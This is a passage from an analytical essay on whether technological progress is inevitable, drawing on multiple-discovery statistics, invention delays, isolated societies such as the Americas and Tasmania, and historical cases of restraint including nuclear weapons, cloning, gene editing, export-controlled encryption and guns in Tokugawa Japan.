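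It is also hard to tell whether two inventors worked independently. Thomas Hancock and Charles Goodyear both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently began only after getting a sample of Goodyear's rubber. Potter left out efforts that looked purely derivative and otherwise mostly trusted historians who called inventions independent.

Potter chose inventions for their eventual effects, so his 38% applies only to world-changing inventions. This is not much of a problem, because those matter most to the inevitability claim. A bigger problem is that his survey, like any list of inventions, cannot show how many equally important ones nobody made.

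### The ideas nobody had

A simple model gives a rough estimate of the number of missed ideas from the number of repeated ones. Suppose that many people are looking for ideas, each has a small chance of finding any particular one, and nobody's success affects anyone else's. If an idea has λ discoverers on average, the number who actually find it follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k discoverers is

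P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

The chance that nobody finds the idea is e^(−λ), and the chance that exactly one person does is λe^(−λ). Among the ideas that people do find, the share with two or more discoverers is therefore

(1 − e^(−λ) − λe^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

When λ is 1, then 36.8% of ideas have no discoverer, another 36.8% have one, and the remaining 26.4% have two or more. Multiples therefore make up 26.4/63.2, or about 42%, of the ideas that are discovered. The table gives the same calculation for other values of λ.

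| Average discoverers per idea | Share of discoveries that are multiples | Share of ideas nobody finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 41% |
| 1 | 42% | 37% |
| 3 | 84% | 5% |

The top row matches the rate Clancy found plausible for scientific papers, and the second matches Potter's rate for successes and near-successes. In this model, more than a third of ideas are never discovered even when 42% of discoveries are multiples, a share that might well lead a historian to call discovery inevitable. With an average of three, the claim of inevitability is much more plausible, since people miss only one idea in twenty.

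However, the model assumes that every idea is equally easy to find and that discoverers do not influence each other. Li and colleagues have good evidence that at least one of these assumptions is wrong. They started with over 40 million journal articles and used a measure called the disruption index to look for papers that replaced earlier work. For a given paper, let N_i be the number of later papers that cite it without citing its references, N_j the number that cite both, and N_k the number that cite only its references. The index is

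D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

A paper's score is close to 1 if later authors cite it and stop citing the work it built on. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and treated those that shared the same most-cited reference as multiple discoveries. The group sizes did not follow a Poisson distribution because there were too many very large groups. The same was true of Merton's list, Simonton's list and the protein database.

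Li and colleagues still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, and that funding and institutions influence how and when they come. But the large groups do not establish this, because they could exist simply because some ideas attract far more people than others. Suppose a fifth of ideas have 4.6 discoverers on average and the other four-fifths have only 0.1. The overall average is still 1, but 70% of discoveries are multiples and nobody finds 73% of ideas. People find 99% of the popular ideas and only about 10% of the rest. As in Clancy's trunk and branches, a high rate of multiples can occur even when many ideas are missed.

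Large groups could also exist because one discovery prompts another, as Goodyear's rubber prompted Hancock's. In that case, we can't assume the second discoverer would have succeeded without the first. James Watson and Francis Crick relied on Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data to build their model of DNA, yet Li and colleagues count her 1953 paper with Raymond Gosling as an independent proposal of the double helix. Both papers depended on her X-ray work. Models that fit the observed multiples equally well can also give different estimates of how many ideas nobody found, so longer lists of multiples will not settle that number.

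The disruption index can also mis-score simultaneous discoveries. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, point out that if one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, later papers that cite both appear to be citing a paper along with its reference. In the most extreme case, the one citation between the pair moves the score from 1 to −1. When they compared the index with their own measure, the ten landmark papers with the largest disagreement all belonged to breakthroughs spread over more than one paper. Li and colleagues have therefore probably missed some multiples. They may also have counted false ones, because two papers can replace the same earlier work without making the same discovery.

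### How long inventions waited

If inventions come as soon as they can, there should be little delay between an invention becoming possible and someone making it. Potter asked the AI model Claude to estimate these delays in *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?*, which (Roughly) Daily's *Great inventions are never, and great discoveries are seldom* reprints at length. For each invention, Claude gave the earliest date someone could plausibly have made it and the earliest date making it would have been straightforward.

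Claude estimated when each of 166 inventions first became plausible and when it became straightforward. Of these, 64% were made within 50 years of the earliest plausible date, and 90% within 50 years of the straightforward date. More than half were made no more than ten years after the straightforward date. But 30 came more than a century after they were plausible, and eight of those came more than a thousand years after. The delays shrank over time, and all 60 inventions from after 1900 came within 50 years of their straightforward date.

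The aeroplane is a typical case of delay. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), which discusses Potter's results, notes that powered flight needed an engine that was powerful for its weight. Such engines appeared around 1880, so someone might have flown in the late 1880s, but the Wright brothers did so in 1903. The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete took far longer to arrive after they became possible. Several of the longest delays are in medicine, where trial and error can do terrible harm. The Japanese surgeon Hanaoka Seishu is said to have crippled his mother and blinded his wife while working out the dose of his anaesthetic.

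Whether an invention came late depends on what counts as the invention, and The Roots of Progress, in *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"*, rightly asks for precision about this. Carpenters in antiquity could have built the "dandy horse", a wooden bicycle without pedals that the rider pushed along with their feet. But it was not much use, and a practical bicycle required the manufacturing methods of the later nineteenth century. The bicycle was therefore thousands of years late if the dandy horse counts as the invention, but roughly on time if only a practical bicycle does.

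Potter says he would not swear to the accuracy of Claude's estimates. Even with better estimates, the list would still omit inventions that people could have made centuries ago but still have not made. A list compiled in 1810 would have left out the stethoscope, which René Laennec invented in 1816 and which had one of the longest delays. Part of the shrinkage in delays may also come from growth in the number of possible inventions. Electricity and chemistry made so many new things possible in the nineteenth century that most items on a list of later inventions would be things that had only recently become possible, even if older possibilities were taking as long as ever to be invented.

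Still, it would be hard to explain 60 out of 60 by selection alone. The results suggest that in a rich society with many engineers, somebody usually makes an important invention within a few decades of when it becomes practical, as long as people can recognise its importance beforehand.

### The Old World and the Americas

These inventors all lived in one connected world. Bell and Gray learned much the same science, bought similar batteries and wire, and applied to the same patent office. Their both inventing the telephone does not show what people with a different science would have built. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if we could replay the tape of life, evolution would take a radically different path. Clancy asks whether a parallel humanity would have invented the wheel, the steam engine and the internet.

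The Americas are the closest thing we have to a second run of technological history. People reached them during the last ice age, and their descendants had almost no contact with the Old World for more than ten thousand years. The first arrivals brought fire, stone tools and warm clothing, but no crops, writing or metalwork. People in both hemispheres went on to domesticate plants, build cities and pyramids, keep calendars, brew beer and pay taxes. Mesopotamians were writing by about 3200 BC, and the people of Mesoamerica, which covers much of Mexico and northern Central America, invented writing independently in the first millennium BC or somewhat earlier. The Spanish soldiers who entered the Aztec capital Tenochtitlan in 1519 found a city bigger than any in Spain, and had little trouble recognising its markets, palaces, aqueducts and priests.

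These similarities are very unlikely to be a coincidence. They are good evidence that people who settle down, grow in number and need to organise themselves tend to arrive at certain broad solutions.

But there were large differences too. Nobody in the Americas smelted iron, made gunpowder or used wheeled vehicles. The Inca ruled perhaps ten million people without writing in the usual sense, and kept records on knotted cords called khipu. Matthijs Maas's *No True Scotland* (2026), part of his series on how else technology might have developed, gives more examples. The people of Cahokia, near what is now St Louis, built a complex hierarchical society without writing, and Pacific islanders made navigational charts out of sticks. Maas thinks such cases show that the technology tree has more workable branches than people naively assume.

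A determinist can reply that these differences came from local resources. Mesoamericans, for example, understood the wheel, because they put wheels on small clay animals, but they had no horses or oxen to pull a cart, and some of the country was so boggy that a horse could sink to its chest in mud. Mann, in *1491*, finds this explanation inadequate because every society in Eurasia eventually used wheels to make pots and grind grain, neither of which requires a road, and no Mesoamerican society did. He adds that the Egyptians took up the wheel some two thousand years after the Mesopotamians, although the two were close neighbours in regular contact. Resources do not explain the lack of ironmaking either, as the Americas have plenty of iron ore.

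Another reply is that the unusual technologies were dead ends, but people usually judge this by what survived. Khipu worked well enough as an empire's records, and stopped serving that purpose because the Spanish conquered the empire. A society with khipu might never have developed calculus or printed manuals, but nobody got the chance to find out. Maas also denies that resources or dead ends can explain all of the cases.

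The better reply is that the Americas were on much the same path but had not got as far. Iron might have come a thousand years later if no ships had arrived from Europe. On this view, the direction of technology can still be fixed, but its pace can vary by thousands of years. The reply can no longer be tested, because the conquest ended the Americas' separate development.

How similar the two histories look also depends on how broadly we describe them. The Inca and the Mesopotamians converged if we describe khipu as a way of keeping records, but diverged if we describe them as a substitute for writing. As with Gilfillan's 21 ways to fly, the evidence for convergence is strongest for broad functions, such as producing food, keeping records and organising labour, and gets weaker as the description becomes more specific.

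There are also very few separate histories to compare. Egypt, Mesopotamia and India traded with each other, so they are not three independent cases, and a generous count of long-separated regions with large farming societies might reach half a dozen. It is also hard to judge how likely an invention was from the number of times it arose. Only the Chinese seem to have invented gunpowder, which may be because it was an unlikely discovery or because other Eurasians, having got it from China, had no reason to invent it again.

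### Which societies count as evidence

Some people dismiss the differences because they occurred in premodern societies, which they say were not properly technological. Maas compares this to the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone defends a claim about a group by disowning any member who contradicts it. He considers several definitions of a "true" technological civilisation and finds problems with all of them.

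If we define a civilisation as a society with monuments, roads and a standing army, it is circular to point out that all civilisations developed them. Judging societies by what they left behind favours those that built in stone. In the second century AD the Kushans built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall in what is now Peshawar, and lightning fires eventually destroyed them completely. Judging societies by how long they lasted has a similar bias, and states with elaborate technology sometimes fell to enemies who had much less of it.

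Maas takes most seriously the view that earlier technologies matter only if they led to the industrial revolution. Heilbroner held a similar view in a later essay, where he wrote that capitalism creates an "economic force field" that guides technical change, so historians can say more about the path technology took in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. Maas answers that historians still disagree about what made industrialisation possible. It might have been cheap coal, the printing press, a dense population, a culture of improvement or a long enough run of luck, and each explanation makes different earlier choices relevant. Most of the advanced farming states never industrialised, so this standard would exclude them too.

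Heilbroner's distinction is useful for testing a specific mechanism, though Maas is right that nobody should exclude whole societies because of a label. Competitive selection, for example, requires rivals who can threaten or copy each other. The Inca and the Spanish were not rivals before the 1530s, so their earlier differences are no evidence against it. The Spanish conquest that followed is some evidence for it, though smallpox and Inca civil war helped the Spanish a great deal. We can check whether a society had nearby rivals, large markets or professional inventors without first asking whether its technology was unusual, which avoids the circularity that Maas objects to. On this test, premodern cases count strongly against the claim that technology takes one path everywhere, but only weakly against the claim that it does so under modern competition.

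Modern societies have sometimes lost contact too, though never for long. Clancy describes how the First World War split scientists into two camps. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Researchers in the two camps had worked on similar subjects before the war, but the titles of their papers grew less alike every year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians who followed Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold developed whole fields that Americans barely worked on. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might have helped before he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on similar problems.

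These countries were modern, rich, scientifically advanced and intensely competitive, and their researchers still went in different directions within a few years. But a country rarely loses a war because it neglected a branch of pure mathematics, so competition put little pressure on the two sides to converge. Their weapons were more alike, as a determinist would expect, but espionage makes the similarity hard to interpret. The first Soviet atomic bomb, for example, was closely copied from an American design that spies had obtained.

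### Tasmania and the loss of skills

Ellul held that technical progress is irreversible within a civilisation, and most versions of the inevitability claim assume at least that societies keep what they have learned. Tasmania is the standard counterexample. Rising seas separated it from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and its people, who probably numbered a few thousand, had no known further contact with outsiders until Europeans arrived. expanding.mind's *The Rational Optimist*, an outline of a book by the science writer Matt Ridley, attributes the loss of bone tools, fish hooks and boomerangs to this isolation.

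The evidence is strongest for bone tools. Archaeologists have found them in older layers of Tasmanian sites but not in layers from the last 3,000 years or so, and fish bones largely disappear at about the same time. The case for boomerangs depends more on comparison with the mainland, so it is less clear that Tasmanians ever had them.

In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model of how a small population could lose skills without anyone wanting to. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Copying is difficult, so a typical learner falls short of that person by an amount α. But learners also vary, through mistakes and experiments, and β measures how much. A few of them may get lucky and do better than the person they copied, and this is more likely in a large group. Henrich assumed that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with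 a longer tail on the upper side. The best of N people is then ahead of the average by β ln N, and the change in average skill from one generation to the next is

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of people who learn from each other, ln is the natural logarithm, and 0.577 is a constant that comes from the shape of the distribution. Average skill rises if N is above the threshold

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

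and falls if N is below it. For a fairly simple skill with α/β = 7, the threshold is about 616 people. For a harder one with α/β = 9, it is about 4,550. A population of 4,000 would therefore get better at the simple skill and gradually worse at the hard one. If the same people were still in touch with a much larger population on the mainland, they could keep both. Nobody in the model becomes less intelligent or decides to give anything up.

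The threshold is sensitive to numbers that nobody has measured. Raising α/β from 7 to 9 multiplies the threshold by more than seven, and there is no obvious way to find out what the ratio was for making a bone point. The model shows only that isolation could have caused the losses.

The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for the place where they lived. He argued that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on how risky their food supply is and how often they move camp than on population size. In that case, Tasmanians may have stopped making bone tools because the tools were no longer worth the effort. Krist Vaesen and three colleagues added in 2016 that Henrich's result depends on learners having access to the best toolmaker in the whole population. If children learn mainly from their parents, as they often do in small societies, population size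 matters much less. They also found little support for an effect of population size in records of hunter-gatherers or in archaeological evidence. However, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd had found in 2010 that Pacific island societies with more people had more kinds of fishing gear, though they compared only ten societies.

Henrich and Read disagree about why the Tasmanians stopped making bone tools, but both explanations count against the idea that technology only moves forward. Henrich's implies that people can lose a technique by accident, and Read's that they can do without one for thousands of years because it does not suit them.

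Eight billion people with printed books are in no danger of forgetting how to make needles. But N in Henrich's formula is the number of people who learn a particular skill from each other, and for some modern skills that number is tiny. In the 2000s, the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons needed more of a secret material called Fogbank, but it had kept few records of how to make it, and almost everyone who knew had retired or left. Its staff took years to work out the process again, helped by knowing it was possible.

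### Order, delay and the limits of backups

Heilbroner was right that some inventions have to wait for others, as bronze had to wait for smelted copper. But the order in which inventions appeared does not by itself show which ones were necessary for later ones. Asterisk's *the universal tech tree* describes a project by Étienne Fortier-Dubois to put all major innovations on one timeline, with the connections between them. A chart like this shows which inventions people actually built on, but not whether they could have managed without them. The Aztecs built Tenochtitlan without iron or wheeled carts, so neither is a prerequisite for a large city. Someone looking at a chart of the Old World alone could easily think both were, because they come before nearly all of the largest cities there.

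So the evidence favours a loose sequence, in which some steps must come before others but many could come in a different order or not at all. The timing varies much more than the order. People in Anatolia were smelting iron well over 2,500 years before Columbus sailed, while people in the Americas had not started when he arrived. This difference does not show that anyone was controlling the pace.

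Repeated inventions show that a single inventor rarely has much control over whether something gets invented. If Bell had given up in 1875, people would still have had telephones. But having several inventors helps only if whatever stops one doesn't also stop the others. In the Poisson model, an idea with three discoverers on average is missed only 5% of the time. If a law or a lack of money makes every potential discoverer 90% less likely to succeed, the average falls from 3 to 0.3, and the chance that nobody finds the idea rises to 74%. Bell and Gray could each have supplied the telephone if the other had failed, but both needed customers, investors and permission to string wires, and a government that withheld permission could have held up both.

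The evidence is weakest on how people use inventions, because the same invention can serve very different purposes. For centuries, Mesoamericans put wheels on clay animals while Eurasians put them on war chariots.

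## Technologies that were stopped, delayed or given up

If one law can stop every potential inventor at once, there should be technologies that people could have developed but chose not to. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, lists about twenty candidates. The physicist Edward Teller had plans for a ten-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early kind of internet.

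Maas found that people stopped developing technologies for many reasons. Sometimes they thought a technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. Other projects ended because of political instability, disputes between institutions or diplomatic bargaining. The risks, a treaty, their country's standing or public pressure made people hold back in only a few cases. In England, inventors and investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

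Some of the entries are delays rather than restraint. Weavers worked for about five thousand years without the flying shuttle, introduced in 1733, because nobody had thought of it. Maas separates such delays from deliberate decisions but describes no method for finding either kind, so we can't use the list to estimate how often people hold back, just as we couldn't use Merton's list of repeated inventions to estimate how often people make the same discovery.

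Maas thinks the true number of cases is probably higher, because people remember the dangerous weapons that states built, while the ones they didn't build end up as "obscure footnotes". Historians who come across an abandoned project may also assume that it could never have worked, and that its sponsors would otherwise have raced to build it.

### The early electric car

The opposite mistake is to credit people with restraint when the technology was not good enough. When Maas posted the essay on an online forum, one reader raised this worry about electric cars. They sold about as well as petrol cars in America around 1900 and then declined. Maas attributes the decline to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and dreamed of touring. The reader found this very implausible and blamed the batteries, whose energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Another reader replied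 that culture and engineering are hard to separate, since people thought electric cars feminine partly because they made shorter trips and did not need a hand crank.

Energy density and price support the first reader's view. A kilogram of petrol holds about 12 kilowatt-hours of energy, while a kilogram of lead-acid battery held perhaps 0.03 at best. Even an engine that wasted 85% of the energy in its fuel would get 1.8 kilowatt-hours from each kilogram, about sixty times as much as the battery supplied. Petrol cars were also cheaper, at $650 in 1912 compared with about $1,750 for an electric roadster. People who wanted to drive out of town had good reasons to buy petrol cars, regardless of their views on masculinity.

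A case is better evidence of restraint if the people who stopped had good reason to think the technology would work, and if someone else later built it. Nuclear weapons clearly meet both conditions.

### Nuclear weapons

Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Nine states have nuclear weapons now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. If the count includes all nine, 22 to 29 of the programmes (71–76%) did not produce an arsenal that exists today.

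However, the count combines governments that only considered a bomb with at least one that built several and gave them up. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Sweden did years of research and stopped in the late 1960s, although it belonged to no military alliance. Iraq was forced to stop, so it is not an example of restraint. Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, and international inspectors took apart the rest of the programme after the 1991 Gulf War.

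South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons programmes under heavy pressure from the United States, which they both relied on for protection. A protector's nuclear weapons partly substitute for a country's own, but a state without such a protector may have no substitute.

None of these decisions kept nuclear weapons out of the world. Humanity needs only one builder to develop a technology, and the United States built the first nuclear weapons in 1945. The states that held back afterwards limited how far the weapons spread. The nuclear-armed states have also cut the world's stock from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, so people have had considerable control over the number of weapons.

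### Whether people could forget the bomb

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented, contrary to the common view that the knowledge will always be there. Designing them takes both explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, and tacit knowledge, which they can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. Physics textbooks will survive, but if bomb designers retire without training successors, their tacit knowledge will be lost, and anyone who wants a bomb later will have to do some of the inventing again. Tasmanians may have lost the skill of making bone tools in a similar way.

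The wartime bomb project shows how much work it takes to get from the physics to a working weapon. As MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines*, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos, because he thought designing a bomb would be easy once someone had made the plutonium. The first plans for the laboratory included 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

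Its physicists had expected to buy a gun from the military that would shoot one piece of nuclear material into another, but no existing gun was suitable. They then discovered that a gun would not work for plutonium from reactors, because the plutonium was likely to start reacting too early and fizzle. They had to use explosives to squeeze a plutonium core evenly from all sides, and it was very hard to mould the explosives without cracks or bubbles. Even in the 1980s, after decades of tests, American designers called a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25% of the expected size.

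Later atomic bomb programmes could not simply copy the first. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, note that the Soviet Union still needed four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans took to build the original. This is weaker evidence of the difficulty of copying than it seems, because much of the Soviet effort went into producing plutonium in a country devastated by war.

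Iraq is a better example. It bought furnaces, high-speed cameras and computer programs from Western companies, and its scientists searched the published literature thoroughly. In 1991, after about fifteen years, it still had no finished design for a nuclear bomb. MacKenzie attributes much of the delay to a lack of skilled people. The bomb Iraq was considering was so unstable that a fire or a minor knock might have set it off.

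MacKenzie also gives reasons not to rely too heavily on this argument. Anyone rebuilding the bomb would know that it can be done, which the first designers did not. They could learn some of the skills in the nuclear power industry or from work with ordinary explosives. Nearly every known programme was meant to produce a sophisticated arsenal, but a group that bought nuclear material and wanted only a crude bomb might need much less skill.

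North Korea's experience since then fits the argument but also shows its limits. Its first test, in 2006, was much weaker than planned, as one might expect from people who were still learning. A lack of experience can slow down even a determined state, but by 2017 North Korea, though poor and isolated, had tested a bomb several times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

So "uninventing" the bomb would mainly mean making it slow to rebuild. MacKenzie suggests that after perhaps two generations without design work, a state might need so long to recreate its arsenal that others would notice before it finished. This would require inspectors, good intelligence and control over nuclear materials, as well as forgetting how to design the weapons. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) similarly treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a system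 that also includes materials, institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons.

### Cloned and gene-edited children

Mechanize's founders find human cloning the hardest example to explain. Scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, the only lamb from 277 attempts. Many countries soon banned human cloning, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly called for a worldwide ban in a non-binding declaration. The United States never passed a federal law against it, though several states did. A company linked to a religious sect announced a cloned baby in 2002 but offered no evidence, and nobody has credibly claimed one since. In 2018 Chinese researchers reported cloning two macaques, which makes it hard to argue that cloning a primate is impossible.

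People gave up little by not cloning humans. Infertile couples have other treatments, and almost nobody needs a child who is a genetic copy of someone else. Medical researchers had wanted cloned embryos as a source of stem cells, but in 2007 they learned to make similar cells from ordinary human skin. Cloning also had a low success rate in animals, so attempts in humans would probably have caused many miscarriages and sick babies. Barnett and colleagues think we can learn little from one generation without cloning, because any competitive advantage would take many decades, if not centuries, to appear.

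Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that later generations can inherit. A 1997 European convention forbids it in the countries that have joined, and dozens of countries have laws or guidelines against it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born in 2019. A Chinese court sent He to prison for three years, and China then made it a crime to implant edited or cloned embryos.

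He Jiankui's patients did not need embryo editing, because clinics can already help men with HIV have uninfected children. Couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can usually screen their embryos and choose a healthy one. But the few who can't may have no alternative to editing if they want a healthy child genetically related to them both.

Pressure to relax the restraint has grown, though in May 2025 three organisations that represent cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. Later that year Preventive, an American start-up, announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe. Since 2015 Congress has barred American regulators from considering applications to try it in patients, under a rule it has kept renewing, including in the budget for 2026. The rule does not stop a company from looking for a more permissive country.

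He Jiankui's experiment shows that a small team can break a ban if it is willing to face the consequences. But other clinics did not rush to follow, so one breach need not end the restraint. They held back partly because there was little to gain. Editing embryos would not let a company quickly take over its rivals' markets, so these cases don't tell us much about technologies that would.

### Strong encryption

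In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies generally had to limit the keys in exported encryption software to 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Forty bits allow about 1.1 trillion keys, few enough for computers to search through. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the export version of the Netscape web browser in eight days using idle computers. At the same speed, searching through the 128-bit keys of the domestic version would have taken trillions of trillions of years.

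The United States government could not keep stronger encryption from leaving the country. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon went abroad over the internet. Barnett and colleagues write that the United States prosecuted developers, but prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case without charging him. His supporters also found that the export rules covered software but not books. They printed the program's source code in books and sent them abroad, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the working program.

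In 1993 the US government announced the Clipper Chip, a plan to control how people used encryption. The chip would encrypt telephone calls well, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves. Few people wanted to buy a secure telephone that the government could unlock, and foreigners had even less reason to. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could also get around the police access. Each call carried a block of data that police needed to unlock it, but the chip checked that the block was genuine with a number only 16 bits long, so a user could try fake blocks until one passed, which takes about 65,536 (2^16) attempts. The government abandoned the plan within a few years.

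MacKenzie and Spinardi's distinction helps explain why these efforts failed. Encryption software is almost entirely explicit knowledge, because a program contains all the instructions a computer needs. People could download PGP and use it that afternoon, whereas building a nuclear bomb from stolen plans still took years. Foreigners could also write their own software. British government cryptographers had worked out the main idea behind PGP in the early 1970s and kept it secret, but American academics discovered it independently and published it in 1976.

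American companies complained that export controls on encryption were losing them sales to foreign competitors, and in 1999 an appeals court panel ruled that source code was a form of speech. In January 2000 the government allowed the export of most strong encryption products. Until then, the controls had left many people abroad with weaker encryption, because they used whatever came with their browser. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still supported the weak, export-grade keys of the 1990s, and that attackers could trick the sites into using them.

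### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Perhaps the most famous story of a society giving up a technology comes from Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), a review of the book, summarises its account. Portuguese sailors brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths quickly learned to make excellent ones. In 1575 one army brought 10,000 gunners to a battle. But in the early seventeenth century the new Tokugawa government made gunmaking a monopoly and allowed very little of it. Perrin thought the main reason was that samurai, who had trained for years with the sword, resented peasants who could learn to shoot them in far less time. He concluded that people can control technology.

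Watt doubted that one could draw such a general conclusion from a feudal country that had closed itself off and was at peace. Historians of Japan have a more basic objection, that the Japanese did not give up guns. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, collects their evidence from local records. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had 200. The 955 households of one mountain district owned 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. After a rebellion in 1637–38, a lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his territory, and his successor returned them the next year. One estimate puts the national total at 150,000 to 200,000 guns.

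Perrin was right that production fell. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, an essay from 2021, reports that for most of the eighteenth century the official gunsmiths had a standing order for 35 large guns one year and 250 small ones the next. It quotes Alexander Astroth, who argues that the government deliberately ended the manufacture and improvement of guns, and Peter Lorge, who thinks that peace had made them irrelevant. Both explanations can be true, because a government can more easily restrict weapons that nobody expects to need in a war. The government did not completely control gunmaking, however. The lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gunmaking and set up his own works, according to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a page from the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism (MLIT).

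Japan mostly gave up improving its guns. According to MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, the matchlock remained the country's main firearm for more than three centuries, while Western armies moved on to newer designs. Maas's survey includes this case among its examples of restraint, but describes it less accurately as a 250-year firearms ban.

The Japanese also restrained how they used the guns they had. Farmers mostly used theirs against boars, deer and other animals that damaged crops. Enomoto describes an informal agreement under which lords and villagers did not shoot at each other. Villagers sometimes took guns to an uprising, but they fired them as signals. Villages also monitored who had guns, and one refused to let a man keep his for another year because he seemed selfish. These arrangements came under strain in the nineteenth century, when more people lost their land and some became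 armed outlaws, but they had worked fairly well for about two centuries in a country full of guns. Perrin's example is therefore much better evidence that people can control how a technology is used than that they can get rid of it.

The table compares the four cases, with cloning and gene editing on separate rows.

| Technology | Who held back | What they gave up | Substitute | How long | Did the knowledge survive? |
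|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Most states that considered them | Arsenals of their own | An ally's weapons, for some states | More than 50 years in some cases | Yes, though practical skills fade |
| Human cloning | Nearly everyone able to attempt it | Cloned children | Other fertility treatments | About 30 years so far | Yes |
| Heritable gene editing | Nearly everyone, with one known breach | Edited children | Embryo screening, for most couples | Since the 2010s | Yes |
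| Strong encryption | American exporters, under legal pressure | Foreign sales of strong products | Only weaker encryption | Less than ten years after PGP | Yes, in books and online |
| Guns in Japan | The Tokugawa government and most lords | Large-scale production and new designs | Swords and bows, with little need for either in peacetime | About 250 years | Yes |

In every row the knowledge survived, so restraint depended on people continuing to hold back.

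### Testing Mechanize's rule

Mechanize's rule is that people cannot forgo a technology whose advantages are quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable. The rule exempts nuclear power because, as Barnett and colleagues point out, people can use coal, oil, gas or hydroelectric power instead. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 and still had enough electricity, although it burned more coal during the phase-out than it would have with the reactors running. A substitute can make it practical to give up a technology, even if the substitute does more harm. Germany's decision did not bind other countries. France still gets most of its electricity from reactors, and China is building many new ones.

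The rule fits the four cases fairly well. Nuclear weapons gave an enormous advantage, and nobody prevented them. Cloning and gene editing offer little or slow advantage, and restraint has mostly held. Japan stopped improving its guns when it had no serious enemies, and rearmed after foreign warships arrived. Encryption fits less well, because the attempt to contain it failed even though it was useful without making its users overwhelmingly richer or stronger than everyone else.

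How easily people can copy a technology seems to matter about as much as what they gain from it. The bomb was worth far more to a state than PGP was to its users, yet after eighty years only nine states have the bomb, while PGP spread worldwide almost immediately. A bomb requires scarce materials, large factories that satellites can detect, and skills that take years to learn. Mechanize's rule omits these requirements, which can't stop the first builder but give everyone else more opportunity to limit the spread.

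Most of the other examples in the Mechanize essay are also about the spread of technology. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press but failed to stop Protestantism. Both technologies already existed, so these examples are evidence about whether rulers could contain them or control their use, not about whether anyone could have prevented their development.

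The essay gives no sign that Barnett and colleagues settled on the rule before they sorted the cases, since the conditions appear only after nuclear power and cloning have come up as apparent exceptions. Drago had a point when he complained about this narrowing, because cases that were used to adjust a rule can't also serve as an independent test of it.

In Mechanize's defence, both conditions also follow from the older theory of competitive selection, which makes the rule more plausible than if they had been added only to save it. But the rule still needs testing on cases that did not help to shape it.

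A technology would refute the rule only if experts had agreed beforehand that it was feasible and would quickly give its first owners a decisive advantage. At least two rivals would also have to be able to build it, and all of them would have to refrain. The rule's defenders accept that people may delay a technology, so they would have to say how long the restraint must last.

The test is also lopsided, because one builder anywhere confirms the rule, while refuting it requires everyone to hold back. That is reasonable if the question is whether a technology will ever exist, but less so if the rule is meant to show one company or country what difference its own restraint would make.

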